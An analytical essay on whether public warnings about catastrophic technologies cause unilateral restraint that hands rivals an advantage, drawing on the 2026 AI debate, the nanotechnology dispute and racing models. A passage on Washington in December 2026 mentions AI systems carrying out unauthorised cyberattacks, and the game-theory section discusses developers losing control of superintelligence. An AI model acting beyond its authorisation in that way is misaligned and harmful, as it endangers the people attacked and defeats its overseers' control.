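# Whether public warnings about catastrophic technology risks cause unilateral restraint that hands advantage to rivals

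## The claim and the four steps it depends on

Scientists and company heads have sometimes warned the public that a technology they know well could kill very large numbers of people. Critics often reply that even sincere warnings do harm, because only the conscientious listen and hold back, while less scrupulous competitors carry on and take the lead. Defenders of the warnings answer that governments cannot write rules in time for a danger that nobody discusses openly. The argument has come up over nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

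In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking the industry to slow its most advanced work so that safety measures could catch up. Donald Trump dismissed calls for guardrails as a conspiracy that would benefit only China. Tim Higgins of The Wall Street Journal, quoted in The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*, argued more calmly that if Anthropic alone slows down, it will fall behind OpenAI, and if every American laboratory does, the United States will probably fall behind China.

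This is a claim about causes, and it needs four things to be true:

1. A public warning changes a decision that somebody would otherwise have made differently.
2. The change is restraint.
3. The rival does not match it.
4. The rival gains something that matters.

An invented example in which the critics are right about every step shows how much their claim depends on each one. Two companies, Arden and Brack, are developing a livestock vaccine that spreads from animal to animal on its own. Arden is eight months ahead. Its chief virologist writes in a newspaper that the vaccine strain could mutate and kill people on a large scale. Arden's board had been ready to launch the vaccine but delays it by a year. Brack carries on, reaches the market four months before Arden and signs the big farms to ten-year contracts.

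The example would no longer support the claim if any one of four facts changed. First, Arden's vaccine might have failed its last trial, and the board might already have decided to wait when the article came out. Brack would still win the contracts, but not because of the article. Second, the board might respond to the article by doubling the budget to produce a safer strain before Brack can release a dangerous one. The warning would then have sped Arden up. Third, Brack's insurers might also read the article and refuse to cover a release, in which case both companies would wait and Arden would keep its eight-month lead. Fourth, Arden might delay by five months instead of twelve and still launch three months before Brack, which would have closed most of the gap but gained nothing from it.

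The four steps together are less likely to hold than the weakest one alone. For illustration, if each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all four would hold about 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). Even if the probability is low, the critics' worry still matters, because the advantage at stake could be a decisive weapon.

### Warnings, restraint, rivals and leads

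A public warning is a statement made openly by people with technical standing that a technology could cause mass death or worse. A private warning is the same statement made by the same people to a government in a secret memo. A public warning reaches voters, employees, insurers and investors, any of whom can press for restraint, and it also reaches rivals.

Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or give up developing or using a technology that one could have pursued. A laboratory that stops because it has run out of money or ideas has therefore not restrained itself. Restraint is unilateral if it does not depend on rivals doing the same, and conditional if a party offers or keeps it only as long as rivals match it. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival slowed too, whereas the delay it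 announced in November 2026 had no such condition. Conditional restraint gives a rival little advantage because it lapses when the rival refuses to join, so the critics' claim concerns unilateral restraint.

A rival is a state or company competing for the same technology, at home or abroad. The same restraint can be unilateral towards one rival and matched by another. A law that slowed every American laboratory equally would leave their ranking at home unchanged, but it would still be unilateral restraint towards China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made a similar distinction when he told reporters that AI companies that want to slow down should do so, but that the country would lose its edge under a national moratorium (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

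A lead is how far one side is ahead, measured in months of progress. Using months for both the lead and the delay allows a rough sum. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. Amodei's own estimate, which appears in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, was that a few months at most usually separate the American companies from one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If no rival slows, six weeks uses up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only between a ninth and a quarter of the lead over China. (The sum also assumes that a follower's speed does not depend on the leader's, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes in the Chinese case.)

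### Three other complaints about warnings

People who object to public warnings tend to combine several arguments. The Townhall opinion column *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) is a typical example. Its writer starts with Amodei's missed forecasts, then suspects him of wanting rules he can shape to his own advantage. He adds that an American slowdown would not stop developers in China, and that American limits on technology sales have pushed China into building and exporting its own. Only the argument that a slowdown would not stop Chinese developers is part of the claim set out above.

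The claim could hold whether or not the warnings are true. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, called predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. If he is right, the warnings can still cause restraint, and the critics' complaint gets stronger because that restraint brings no safety. If he is wrong, all four steps can still occur, but it is less clear what the rival gains, since the first company or state to reach a dangerous technology may also be the first to suffer the accident.

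The cost of regulation is also a separate issue. An expensive rule can give no one an advantage if it binds all competitors equally, and a developer can lose a close race because of even an inexpensive precaution. The critics need to show a relative loss, and a large compliance bill is evidence of one only if some rival escapes it.

Warnings may also inform rivals. A physicist who announces that a new kind of bomb is possible may prompt another country to start a weapons programme, even if nobody at home holds back. This harm is perhaps worse, but it comes from imitation rather than restraint, so testing for it requires different evidence.

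Even when all four steps hold, the warning was not necessarily a mistake, because the restraint may have prevented a disaster that would have done more harm than losing the lead did.

### Did the warning do it?

The link from the warning to the decision is usually the hardest of the four steps to establish. Governments and companies drop technologies because they cost too much, perform badly or cause an accident, or because a new government has other priorities. Often someone has also warned about the technology, so people can easily credit or blame the warning afterwards. Showing that the warning made the difference would require knowing what the same people would have decided without it, which nobody can observe.

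The cause of Anthropic's delay is unclear, even though the delay is recent and well reported. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay, urging Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI systems. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported the delay as part of the same announcement. Because Amodei runs Anthropic, his own worry, if he is sincere, may have led to both the essay and the delay, with neither causing the other.

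As the Tech Trenches post points out, Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had decided to delay training for more than a month to better protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The November essay therefore cannot have caused that decision, although the September one might have. Amodei, in WPXI, denied that any specific security incident prompted the delay and spoke of holding the company to a higher standard. Outsiders have no independent record of the original start date. The blogger is scathing about the whole affair but still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems sensible, and the prospectus is decent evidence of a delay, but it is much weaker evidence of the motive.

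When a legislature acts, it can also have several causes at once. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Washington in the first days of December, when experts and industry leaders were issuing louder warnings, AI systems had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the Democrats were about to take control of Congress. If Congress passes a strict AI law in 2027, there will be a good case for each explanation. The Business Times says the election and growing public concern had made legislation more likely. These are hardly independent of the warnings, which may have increased public concern, and the cyberattacks may have made earlier warnings easier to believe.

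Some kinds of evidence help show whether a warning caused restraint. A warning cannot have caused a decision made before it. Minutes and private letters, in which people gave their reasons before they had a reputation to protect, are better evidence of motive than memoirs and press releases. If restraint persists after funding returns or the government changes again, then cost or party politics was probably not the only cause.

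With those cautions, one can put the same four questions to any case, old or new.

- *Did the warning change a decision?* Dates and stated reasons are the main evidence, and "in part" will often be the honest answer.
- *Was the change restraint?* Extra safety staff, a larger budget or a faster schedule do not count, and neither does abandoning something that could not have succeeded.
- *Did the rival fail to match it?* Rivals may match restraint by choice, by treaty or because they cannot go on either. They may also refuse because they distrust the warning. Chinese state media called Amodei's September proposal an American containment strategy, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.
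- *Did the rival gain something that mattered?* A market, a military advantage or a lasting lead would count. A few months that made no difference to anything afterwards would not.

A case supports the critics only if the answer to all four questions is "yes." If only the question about the warning gets a "no," the case still shows that holding back can be damaging, but it has no bearing on whether people should keep quiet.

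### Maas's survey of technologies left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, who writes on the law and governance of AI, lists many possible cases of restraint in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog. He argues that dangerous technologies are not always built, even when they promise power or profit. He defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology.

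Some of Maas's examples are delays. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle was invented in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. Other examples are projects that governments considered or began and then dropped. By his count, states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's planned 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material.

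Maas's list is broad enough to include the flying shuttle. As far as anyone knows, nobody decided against using it, because weavers had not thought of it. This is not restraint by his own definition or the one used above, so it is fair to treat the list as leads to follow up.

The obvious objection is that many of these technologies did not work or were not profitable. Maas includes electric cars on the grounds that American buyers of the early 1900s came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but the real reason was probably that batteries of that period stored so little energy. For nuclear-powered aircraft, Maas cites cost as well as risk. If a technology had little value, nothing was lost by giving it up and a rival who continued would have gained nothing, so the case is useless as evidence about competition.

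Maas concedes that decision-makers sometimes dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable or too expensive. He also warns of the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a weapon nobody built was never feasible, and that its potential developers would have raced for it if they could, when they had actually rejected it for moral or political reasons. Projects abandoned early leave few records, while failures of arms control are well remembered, so his list may undercount the cases of restraint. Both points are reasonable, though the first would lower the count and the second would raise it. The objection that technologies were dropped for being unworkable or too expensive is strongest for civilian products, which had to find buyers. It is weaker for nuclear weapons, since the bomb works, though a particular country may still have stopped because of expense or because an ally offered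 protection.

A collection like this shows that restraint sometimes happens with strategically promising technologies, but not how often, because there is no matching list of technologies that people could have held back on and did not. It is also poor evidence on warnings. Treaties, bureaucratic infighting and a mistaken belief about the law account for many of the entries, and Maas finds sincere concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few. His short entries mostly record who stopped and why, rather than what rivals gained. Death dust is a partial exception, since all three powers gave it up and none was left to profit.

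Maas doubts that the record transfers neatly to AI. In his view, unilateral restraint came more easily where development was long and uncertain with no profitable products along the way, where one institution controlled the work, or where the public disliked the technology. He judged these conditions weaker or absent in AI. If he is right about profits, an AI company is less likely to hold back after a warning, which weakens the critics' argument, but its competitors would gain more if it did hold back, which strengthens the argument.

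## The argument in the dispute over nanotechnology

*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the American engineer Eric Drexler, contains one of the fullest early statements of the critics' argument, although the book was itself a warning. It described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build objects by putting atoms and molecules in place. Assemblers that could copy themselves would make almost anything cheap, but they might also escape, outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, an accident that nanotechnologists nicknamed "gray goo". Drexler feared governments as much as accidents, because a state with self-copying assemblers could build a decisive military force at unprecedented speed.

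### Drexler on abstention

Drexler considered how people might try to stop the development of nanotechnology. A researcher who refuses to do the work changes little, because others will do it. A campaign for a national ban could achieve more, but only where the public has power over the government, so its greatest possible success would be to let a more repressive state take the lead. A worldwide ban would avoid this problem, but Drexler doubted that anyone could negotiate or enforce one. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small, useful steps with no natural stopping point, and inspectors cannot find microscopic weapons the way they can find reactors.

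He thought that holding back alone could sometimes be sensible. A country could reasonably argue for giving up nuclear weapons, he wrote, because bombs can destroy a territory but cannot occupy it or govern its people. Assemblers might allow an aggressor to do both, and a country that lagged by a single day could be lost. The argument therefore depends on how much the leader would gain, as well as on the rival's refusal to stop. If the leader gained only a few good years of exports, holding back would be expensive but not disastrous.

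Drexler wanted the democracies to keep a lead large enough for them to proceed carefully, and to be as open as they could about what they were doing, because he thought a secret crash programme might frighten the Soviet Union into attacking. He also wanted activists to press for delays to the most dangerous work until defences were ready. He objected to local bans, which are only one possible result of a warning. His argument applies to warnings in general only if they tend to produce such bans rather than the selective delay he wanted.

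### What Joy proposed

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, felt good about nanotechnology after reading Drexler's book in the 1980s, but later doubted that the technology would work soon, if at all. In 1999 a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and he went back to the book and found its safeguards naive. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the April issue of Wired, Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together.

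Joy thought the three technologies shared a capacity for self-replication. An engineered germ or machine could multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. The technologies also required no rare materials or large plants, so a small group with the right knowledge might kill on a scale once possible only for states. Joy feared an artificial plague, gray goo from a laboratory accident, nanotechnological weapons that attacked only certain places or peoples, and intelligent robots that might displace human beings. He thought such robots possible by 2030 and assemblers quite likely within 20 years.

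Drexler had hoped for "active shields", defensive nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He saw "relinquishment" as the only realistic alternative. This meant limiting development of the technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, though he never listed which lines of research to give up.

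Joy was more specific about verification. Inspectors would need a system like the one for biological weapons but far larger, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Because companies were doing most of the work, governments would have to devise new protections for trade secrets so that firms would accept inspections. Scientists and engineers would take an oath similar to the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy expected strong resistance and admitted that verification becomes harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work.

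All this describes a general agreement with inspections, not one country stopping by itself. But the precedent that gave Joy the most hope was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. It did so without preconditions, reasoning that others could easily copy what it had worked hard to create. Joy's critics mostly attacked him as if he had proposed unilateral restraint, a misreading that his choice of example partly excuses.

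### Whether everyone would have to comply

Max More, a philosopher who helped found the Extropy Institute, a think tank for technological optimists, replied in May with the institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that promised cures, wealth and weapons. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear arms, even though these are comparatively easy to detect. Relinquishment would therefore be partial, disarming responsible people and leaving the technology to the hateful and the authoritarian. He concluded that open societies should speed up and work on defences.

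Joy's best answer is that this race had not yet begun. The builders of the atomic bomb had faced Hitler, but in 2000 the United States had no such enemy, and research was driven by commercial habit, which people can change. This is a fair point about motives, but it would no longer hold once a serious military rival appeared. Some people would surely also refuse to comply, as More argues. This is a bigger problem for Joy because he warns that a few people with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe, so even a few who refused could defeat the ban.

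The same fact counts against More's remedy. Being ahead protects a country from a loose replicator only if it uses its lead to build a working defence, and Drexler had conceded that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than systems able to stop them. More and Joy therefore both needed to know whether a safe defence was possible, an engineering question that nobody could answer in 2000.

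More also argued that relinquishment was immoral because it would prolong disease and ageing. That objection would hold even if every country complied, so it doesn't depend on what rivals do.

### Broad and narrow relinquishment

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the dangers and often defended him against sceptics. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to the breadth of Joy's proposal. He argued that a government could not cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because miniaturisation was leading to it across all of industry, through many separate projects with different goals. Giving up the whole field would be economic suicide for a company or a nation, he wrote, and would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

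He did support narrow relinquishment. One example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare for nanotechnology, that researchers should not build devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which replicators have to fetch the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server, so a machine that escaped could not multiply.

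Joy could reply that he too wanted to limit only what was too dangerous, which would bring the two men's positions fairly close, although his talk of limiting knowledge goes further than a design rule. He could add, as More also observed, that narrow rules bind only the people who accept them. But the complaint that restraint helps rivals applies much less to narrow relinquishment. A factory whose assemblers depend on a central server might make the same goods as one whose assemblers do not, so a competitor who ignored the rule would gain little. Weapons are the exception, since a military buyer might want assemblers that can spread unaided.

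Kurzweil took reassurance from computer viruses, which he estimated had done damage worth less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. He expected a far more vigorous response to replicators that could kill. Joy had already drawn the opposite lesson from networks, where runaway copying causes a nuisance or an outage at worst. Joy's reading is better, because a defence that lets through an occasional infection is good enough for office computers but might be useless against a plague.

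### The period of vulnerability

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee and a Foresight board member, thought the danger might be too little technology. In a passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute, he suggested that dangerous uses may have the advantage while nanotechnology is young, but that people can probably contain them once it matures. Limits like those Joy wanted could slow constructive work and lengthen the "window of vulnerability".

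The effect of limits depends on whom they slow. If attackers could use a technology from 2020 and defenders could stop them from 2030, there would be ten dangerous years. A limit that delayed both by five years would move this period without lengthening it. If the limit delayed defenders by five years but attackers, who mostly ignore it, by only one, the period would grow to 14 years. Joy would answer that no safe defence was coming in time to be useful. In that case the dangerous period would have no end, and delaying its start would only help.

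Reynolds also used Joy's favourite precedent, the ban on biological weapons, against him. In *Wait a Nano-Second*, an article for National Review Online, Reynolds and Kopel (2000) wrote that the Soviet Union had drastically expanded its biological weapons programme after agreeing to the ban, because the Americans were likely to comply and a secret programme would therefore offer a decisive advantage. Drexler had assumed only that rivals would carry on, but Reynolds and Kopel argued that restraint makes them work harder. They predicted that terrorists would also work harder if governments outlawed nanotechnology.

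The example weakens Joy's case, particularly because the Biological Weapons Convention, which he hoped to build on, had no inspection system. His best reply is that cheating under an unverified ban is a reason to verify the next one. Reynolds and Kopel also conceded that nobody ever used the weapons, and accepted the explanation that political and cultural factors had outweighed technical ones. If so, the Soviet Union may have gained very little advantage from its stockpile.

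### American funding after the warning

Both sides were predicting what would happen if Joy's ideas caught on. President Clinton had announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a research programme across several federal agencies, in January 2000, three months before the article appeared. Federal spending on nanotechnology was about $270 million that year. By 2004, according to the historian Patrick McCray, agencies were awarding almost $1 billion a year. The military was not holding back either. Christianity Today's *Let Us Prey* (2003) mentions Defense Department money for an Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies.

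In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. The Act also ordered a study of responsible development, including self-replicating machines. The warnings probably contributed to that requirement, but ordering a study did not restrain research. Spending might have risen even faster if Joy had kept quiet, though the budget more than tripled in four years, which gives little evidence that fear slowed it.

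The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation critical of new technologies, called in 2003 for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, but did not get one. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering rejected a moratorium in their report of July 2004. They recommended safety testing and said industry should avoid releasing manufactured nanoparticles into the environment until scientists knew more about them. They considered self-replicating machines too remote a prospect to need regulation. By then the practical argument was about toxic particles, a more ordinary hazard than the one Joy had described.

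### Did fear of the public shut out molecular manufacturing?

Assemblers are the one area where the warnings may have led to something like restraint. Almost none of the new work involved them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that the initiative's definition of nanotechnology covers atomically precise manufacturing, which is close to what Drexler had in mind, but also nanomaterials and microscopes that have little to do with it. A writer in The New Atlantis reported that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even for the exploratory experiments that the National Research Council had called for in 2006.

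Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, blamed the leaders of the funding coalition. He wrote that they misunderstood and distrusted his vision and feared that public concern about its dangers would interfere with research funding, so they tried to narrow the field to exclude his vision. The Foresight Institute named Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and the initiative's leading scientific spokesman. According to the institute, Smalley saw Joy's article as a threat to government funding and tried to dispel the worry by arguing in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that the machines it warned about were impossible.

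Smalley's technical argument was that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where a chemical reaction happens, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. When they debated in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would bring reactive molecules together, as enzymes do. Smalley replied that enzymes need water and can make only a limited range of materials. He asked what chemistry Drexler had in mind instead, and accused him of frightening children.

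That last remark suggests that Smalley objected to the alarm as well as the chemistry, but it does not show which objection affected where the money went. A sincere belief that assemblers could not work would have been reason enough to fund something else. The accusation also comes from Drexler and the institute he founded, who had lost the argument over funding. Better evidence would be a memo in which an official turned down a promising proposal because of how it would look, but neither Drexler nor the institute produced one.

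Work by Arie Rip, a Dutch philosopher of science and technology, makes the accusation somewhat more believable. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he examined beliefs that people in the field acted on without checking them systematically. One was that the public greets a new technology with delight and then turns against it, as nanotechnologists thought had happened with genetically modified crops. According to Soft Machines' *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a summary by the physicist Richard Jones, Rip found that they thought the public was far more afraid than any survey had shown. Rip called this "nanophobia-phobia".

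His most telling example was *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 thriller about a swarm of deadly nanomachines. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) reported growing worry among scientists about a public backlash, which it attributed to the novel. Insiders expected a film version to make things much worse. Soft Machines' *What happened to Prey* later noted that the film had gone no further than early reports that Fox had bought the rights. McCray (2013), in *Let Us Prey*, cites a 2006 survey in which 42 per cent of Americans had never heard of nanotechnology and another 27 per cent knew only a little. With so little public awareness, there was hardly a widespread backlash at that point, though one could still have developed later.

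Rip's finding is about attitudes, so it cannot show why any particular grant went where it did. It does show how a warning could affect funding without persuading many people, since officials only had to believe that the public was about to panic. In that case they would have dropped assemblers to protect the rest of the budget, not out of the conscientious self-denial that critics of warnings usually describe. Crichton was also partly responsible for the scare, so it cannot be attributed to Joy alone.

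### The four questions applied to nanotechnology

There is no sign that the warning changed decisions about the funded programme as a whole, apart from the study ordered in 2003. It may have partly influenced decisions about molecular manufacturing, where fear of public alarm and doubts about the chemistry were both reasons against funding the work.

Declining to pursue assemblers counts as restraint only if the United States could have built them, or at least made real progress. Drexler thought it could, but Smalley disagreed. The federal government did not fund the experiments that might have helped settle the question.

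No government is known to have run a serious programme to build self-copying assemblers while the United States abstained. The Soviet Union, the rival in Drexler's book, broke up in 1991. Other countries spent heavily on nanotechnology after 2000, but so did the United States.

No country is known to have built an assembler, 40 years after *Engines of Creation* and six years after the date by which Joy thought the breakthrough quite likely, so no rival is known to have gained an advantage from one. This is not evidence that abstaining is safe, because a country that had raced to build assemblers would apparently have gained nothing either.

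## When holding back helps a rival, worked through in a simple model

The dispute over nanotechnology depended on how likely a disaster was and how much the first country to build an assembler would gain, and nobody could measure either. A simple game with invented numbers shows how the two combine and when a warning would help a rival.

### A race between two equals

The invented companies Arden and Brack can stand for any two rivals, including states. This time neither is ahead. Each decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or to hold. They split a prize worth 10 equally if both race or both hold, but a side that races alone takes all of it.

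Racing may also cause a catastrophe, in which each side loses 100 no matter who caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is *r* if one side races, 1.2*r* if both do, and zero if neither does. Arden's average results are as follows, and Brack's mirror them.

| | Brack holds | Brack races |
|---|---|---|
| Arden holds | 5 | −100*r* |
| Arden races | 10 − 100*r* | 5 − 120*r* |

If Brack holds, Arden gets 5 by holding and 10 − 100*r* by racing, so racing is better as long as *r* is below 5 per cent. If Brack races, Arden gets −100*r* by holding and 5 − 120*r* by racing. Racing gains it half the prize but adds 20*r* in expected damage, so racing is better until *r* reaches 25 per cent.

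Below 5 per cent, then, each side should race whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held, since they would split the same prize without the danger. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 5 and 25 per cent, each side should hold if the other holds and race if the other races, which is a trust dilemma. Above 25 per cent, each side should hold even if the other races.

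These thresholds depend on the invented numbers. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, they would fall to 0.5 and 2.5 per cent. They also depend on how much danger a second racer adds. If it added none, Arden would never gain by holding alone, because it would give up its half of the prize and still face the same risk of catastrophe. If it doubled the danger, both thresholds would be 5 per cent and there would be no trust dilemma.

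### Who believes the warning

Suppose both companies initially believe the risk is 3 per cent, so both race. A virologist then announces that it is 30 per cent, and only Arden believes her. Arden holds back while Brack keeps racing. If she is wrong and the risk is 3 per cent, Arden gets −3 and Brack gets 7, whereas each would have got 1.4 if both had raced. This is the outcome that critics of public warnings fear.

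If she is right, holding back gets Arden −30 instead of −31, because cutting the chance of catastrophe from 36 to 30 per cent is worth slightly more to it than the half of the prize it gives up. Brack gains far more from Arden's restraint, going from −31 to −20. Both still do much worse than the 5 each they would get if both held back.

Now suppose that the virologist puts the risk at 10 per cent and convinces both companies. Mutual restraint is now stable, because a company that broke away to race alone would get 10 − 10 = 0 instead of 5. But mutual racing is also stable, at −7 each, because a company that stopped alone would get −10. The warning can therefore lead to restraint but does not guarantee it, and each company has to judge what the other will do. At a risk of 10 per cent, Arden should hold if it thinks there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that Brack will. If the risk is 15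 per cent, that threshold falls to about 17 per cent.

A moderate warning that convinces only Arden need not make it hold back alone. If Arden believes the risk is 10 per cent and knows that Brack still believes it is 3 per cent, Arden will expect Brack to race and will race too. Arden will hold back alone only if it believes the risk is above 25 per cent or misjudges Brack.

In this game, the critics' claim therefore holds only if one side believes the warning more than the other does, and what Arden loses or gains by holding alone depends on whether the warning is true. People who think the risk is 3 per cent will conclude that Arden loses 4.4, while those who think it is 30 per cent will conclude that it gains slightly. Much of their disagreement about restraint is thus about the size of the risk.

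However, Brack finishes 10 ahead of Arden in both cases, and a government facing a hostile state may care about that more than anything else. Drexler feared that a country that fell behind in nanotechnology could lose its independence. If losing the race reduced Arden's payoff by 20, on top of the missed prize, holding back alone would not be worthwhile at any level of risk. At a risk of 10 per cent, Arden would have to be 82 per cent sure that Brack would hold back before doing so itself, compared with 37.5 per cent without the extra loss.

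### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a contest between the United States and China to build superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, would be a trust dilemma. They grant two assumptions that supporters of racing rely on: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first.

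They then argue that the same assumptions are reasons not to race. If the prize is military dominance, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Developers in a hurry are more likely to lose control of the system, which by assumption could defeat any army. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. A state that understood all this would prefer not to build superintelligence if it could trust its rival not to.

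In Katzke and Futerman's table of payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections need not be perfect, because a state needs only enough confidence in its rival's restraint to make holding back the better choice.

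The low figure of one in nine depends on their judgement that losing the race is hardly worse than taking part in one. If the state left behind got −20 instead of 0, it would need to be about 72 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too. Their judgement is defensible, since a race that may end in war or loss of control already threatens everyone's survival, but a government that doubts those dangers has no reason to accept their payoffs. The model also assumes that both states are well informed, and public warnings are one way they might become so.

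An example in the paper shows how distrust can lead even a state worried about superintelligence to build it. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections cut the 20 per cent to 5, the same reasoning would lead it to hold back.

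Katzke and Futerman also consider public promises of restraint. A state that breaks such a promise loses credibility, so making one may reassure the other side a little. But they doubt that any realistic promise would be strong enough when survival is at stake.

Company heads have described their position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with this exchange. In the paper's model, a firm keeps developing when the risk is low, whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

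The second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms speed up, slow down and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. The paper compares two outcomes, racing and pacing, where pacing means slowing to the speed of safety research. Of these two, only racing is stable when the risk is low, both are stable in the middle range, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high. So the three ranges in the game of Arden and Brack don't come only from the numbers chosen for that game. But both of the paper's models assume that the firms agree about the risk, so they cannot show what happens when a warning convinces only one firm.

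They are more useful on secrecy. If rivals learn of a new system only after its release, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. *Racing to Ruin* adds that when firms learn quickly that a rival has stopped, each may wait for the other to stop first, since it loses little by waiting. Faster detection can therefore at first make early stopping harder to sustain.

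### When each team chooses how careful to be

Developers who stay in the race can also choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

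Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, teams differ little in skill, so the easiest way to win is to cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, a μ of 0.5 and full enmity, their formulas give a 75 per cent chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own. The chance rises to 83 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and is also 83 per cent if all capabilities are public. With enmity halved to 0.5, the chances in those three cases are 50, 78 and 67 per cent.

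Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the low-enmity example because a team that can see it is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead. Under private knowledge, a weak team knows only its own capability and skimps on safety for fear that its rival is stronger. When capability matters more, private knowledge becomes the safer of the two, because at least one team is then likely to be strong enough not to take big risks.

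The information in the model is about who is ahead, and every team already knows how dangerous the work is, so this is not an argument against public warnings. A warning would add to the problem only if it also revealed someone's progress, as an announcement by a leading company might. If a warning convinced every team that disaster would be worse than they had thought, losing to a rival would seem less terrible by comparison. In the model, that would be a fall in enmity, which always reduces the danger.

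### Spending a lead on caution

When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level in this model equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. It can choose a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3, which would give it a 30 per cent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by lowering its safety level to overtake. A bigger lead would let the leader be more careful.

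The same holds for a lead measured in months. Arden and Brack started level, so holding meant giving up the prize. Suppose instead that Arden has its original eight-month lead and the race ends when someone finishes. The finished product has a 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, and six months of safety work would halve that chance. If Arden hurries, it averages 10 − 10 = 0. If it pauses for six months, it still finishes two months ahead and averages 10 − 5 = 5. This unilateral restraint shortens Arden's lead but doesn't give Brack the prize. A ten-month pause would give Brack the prize and leave Arden at −10 if Brack skips the safety work.

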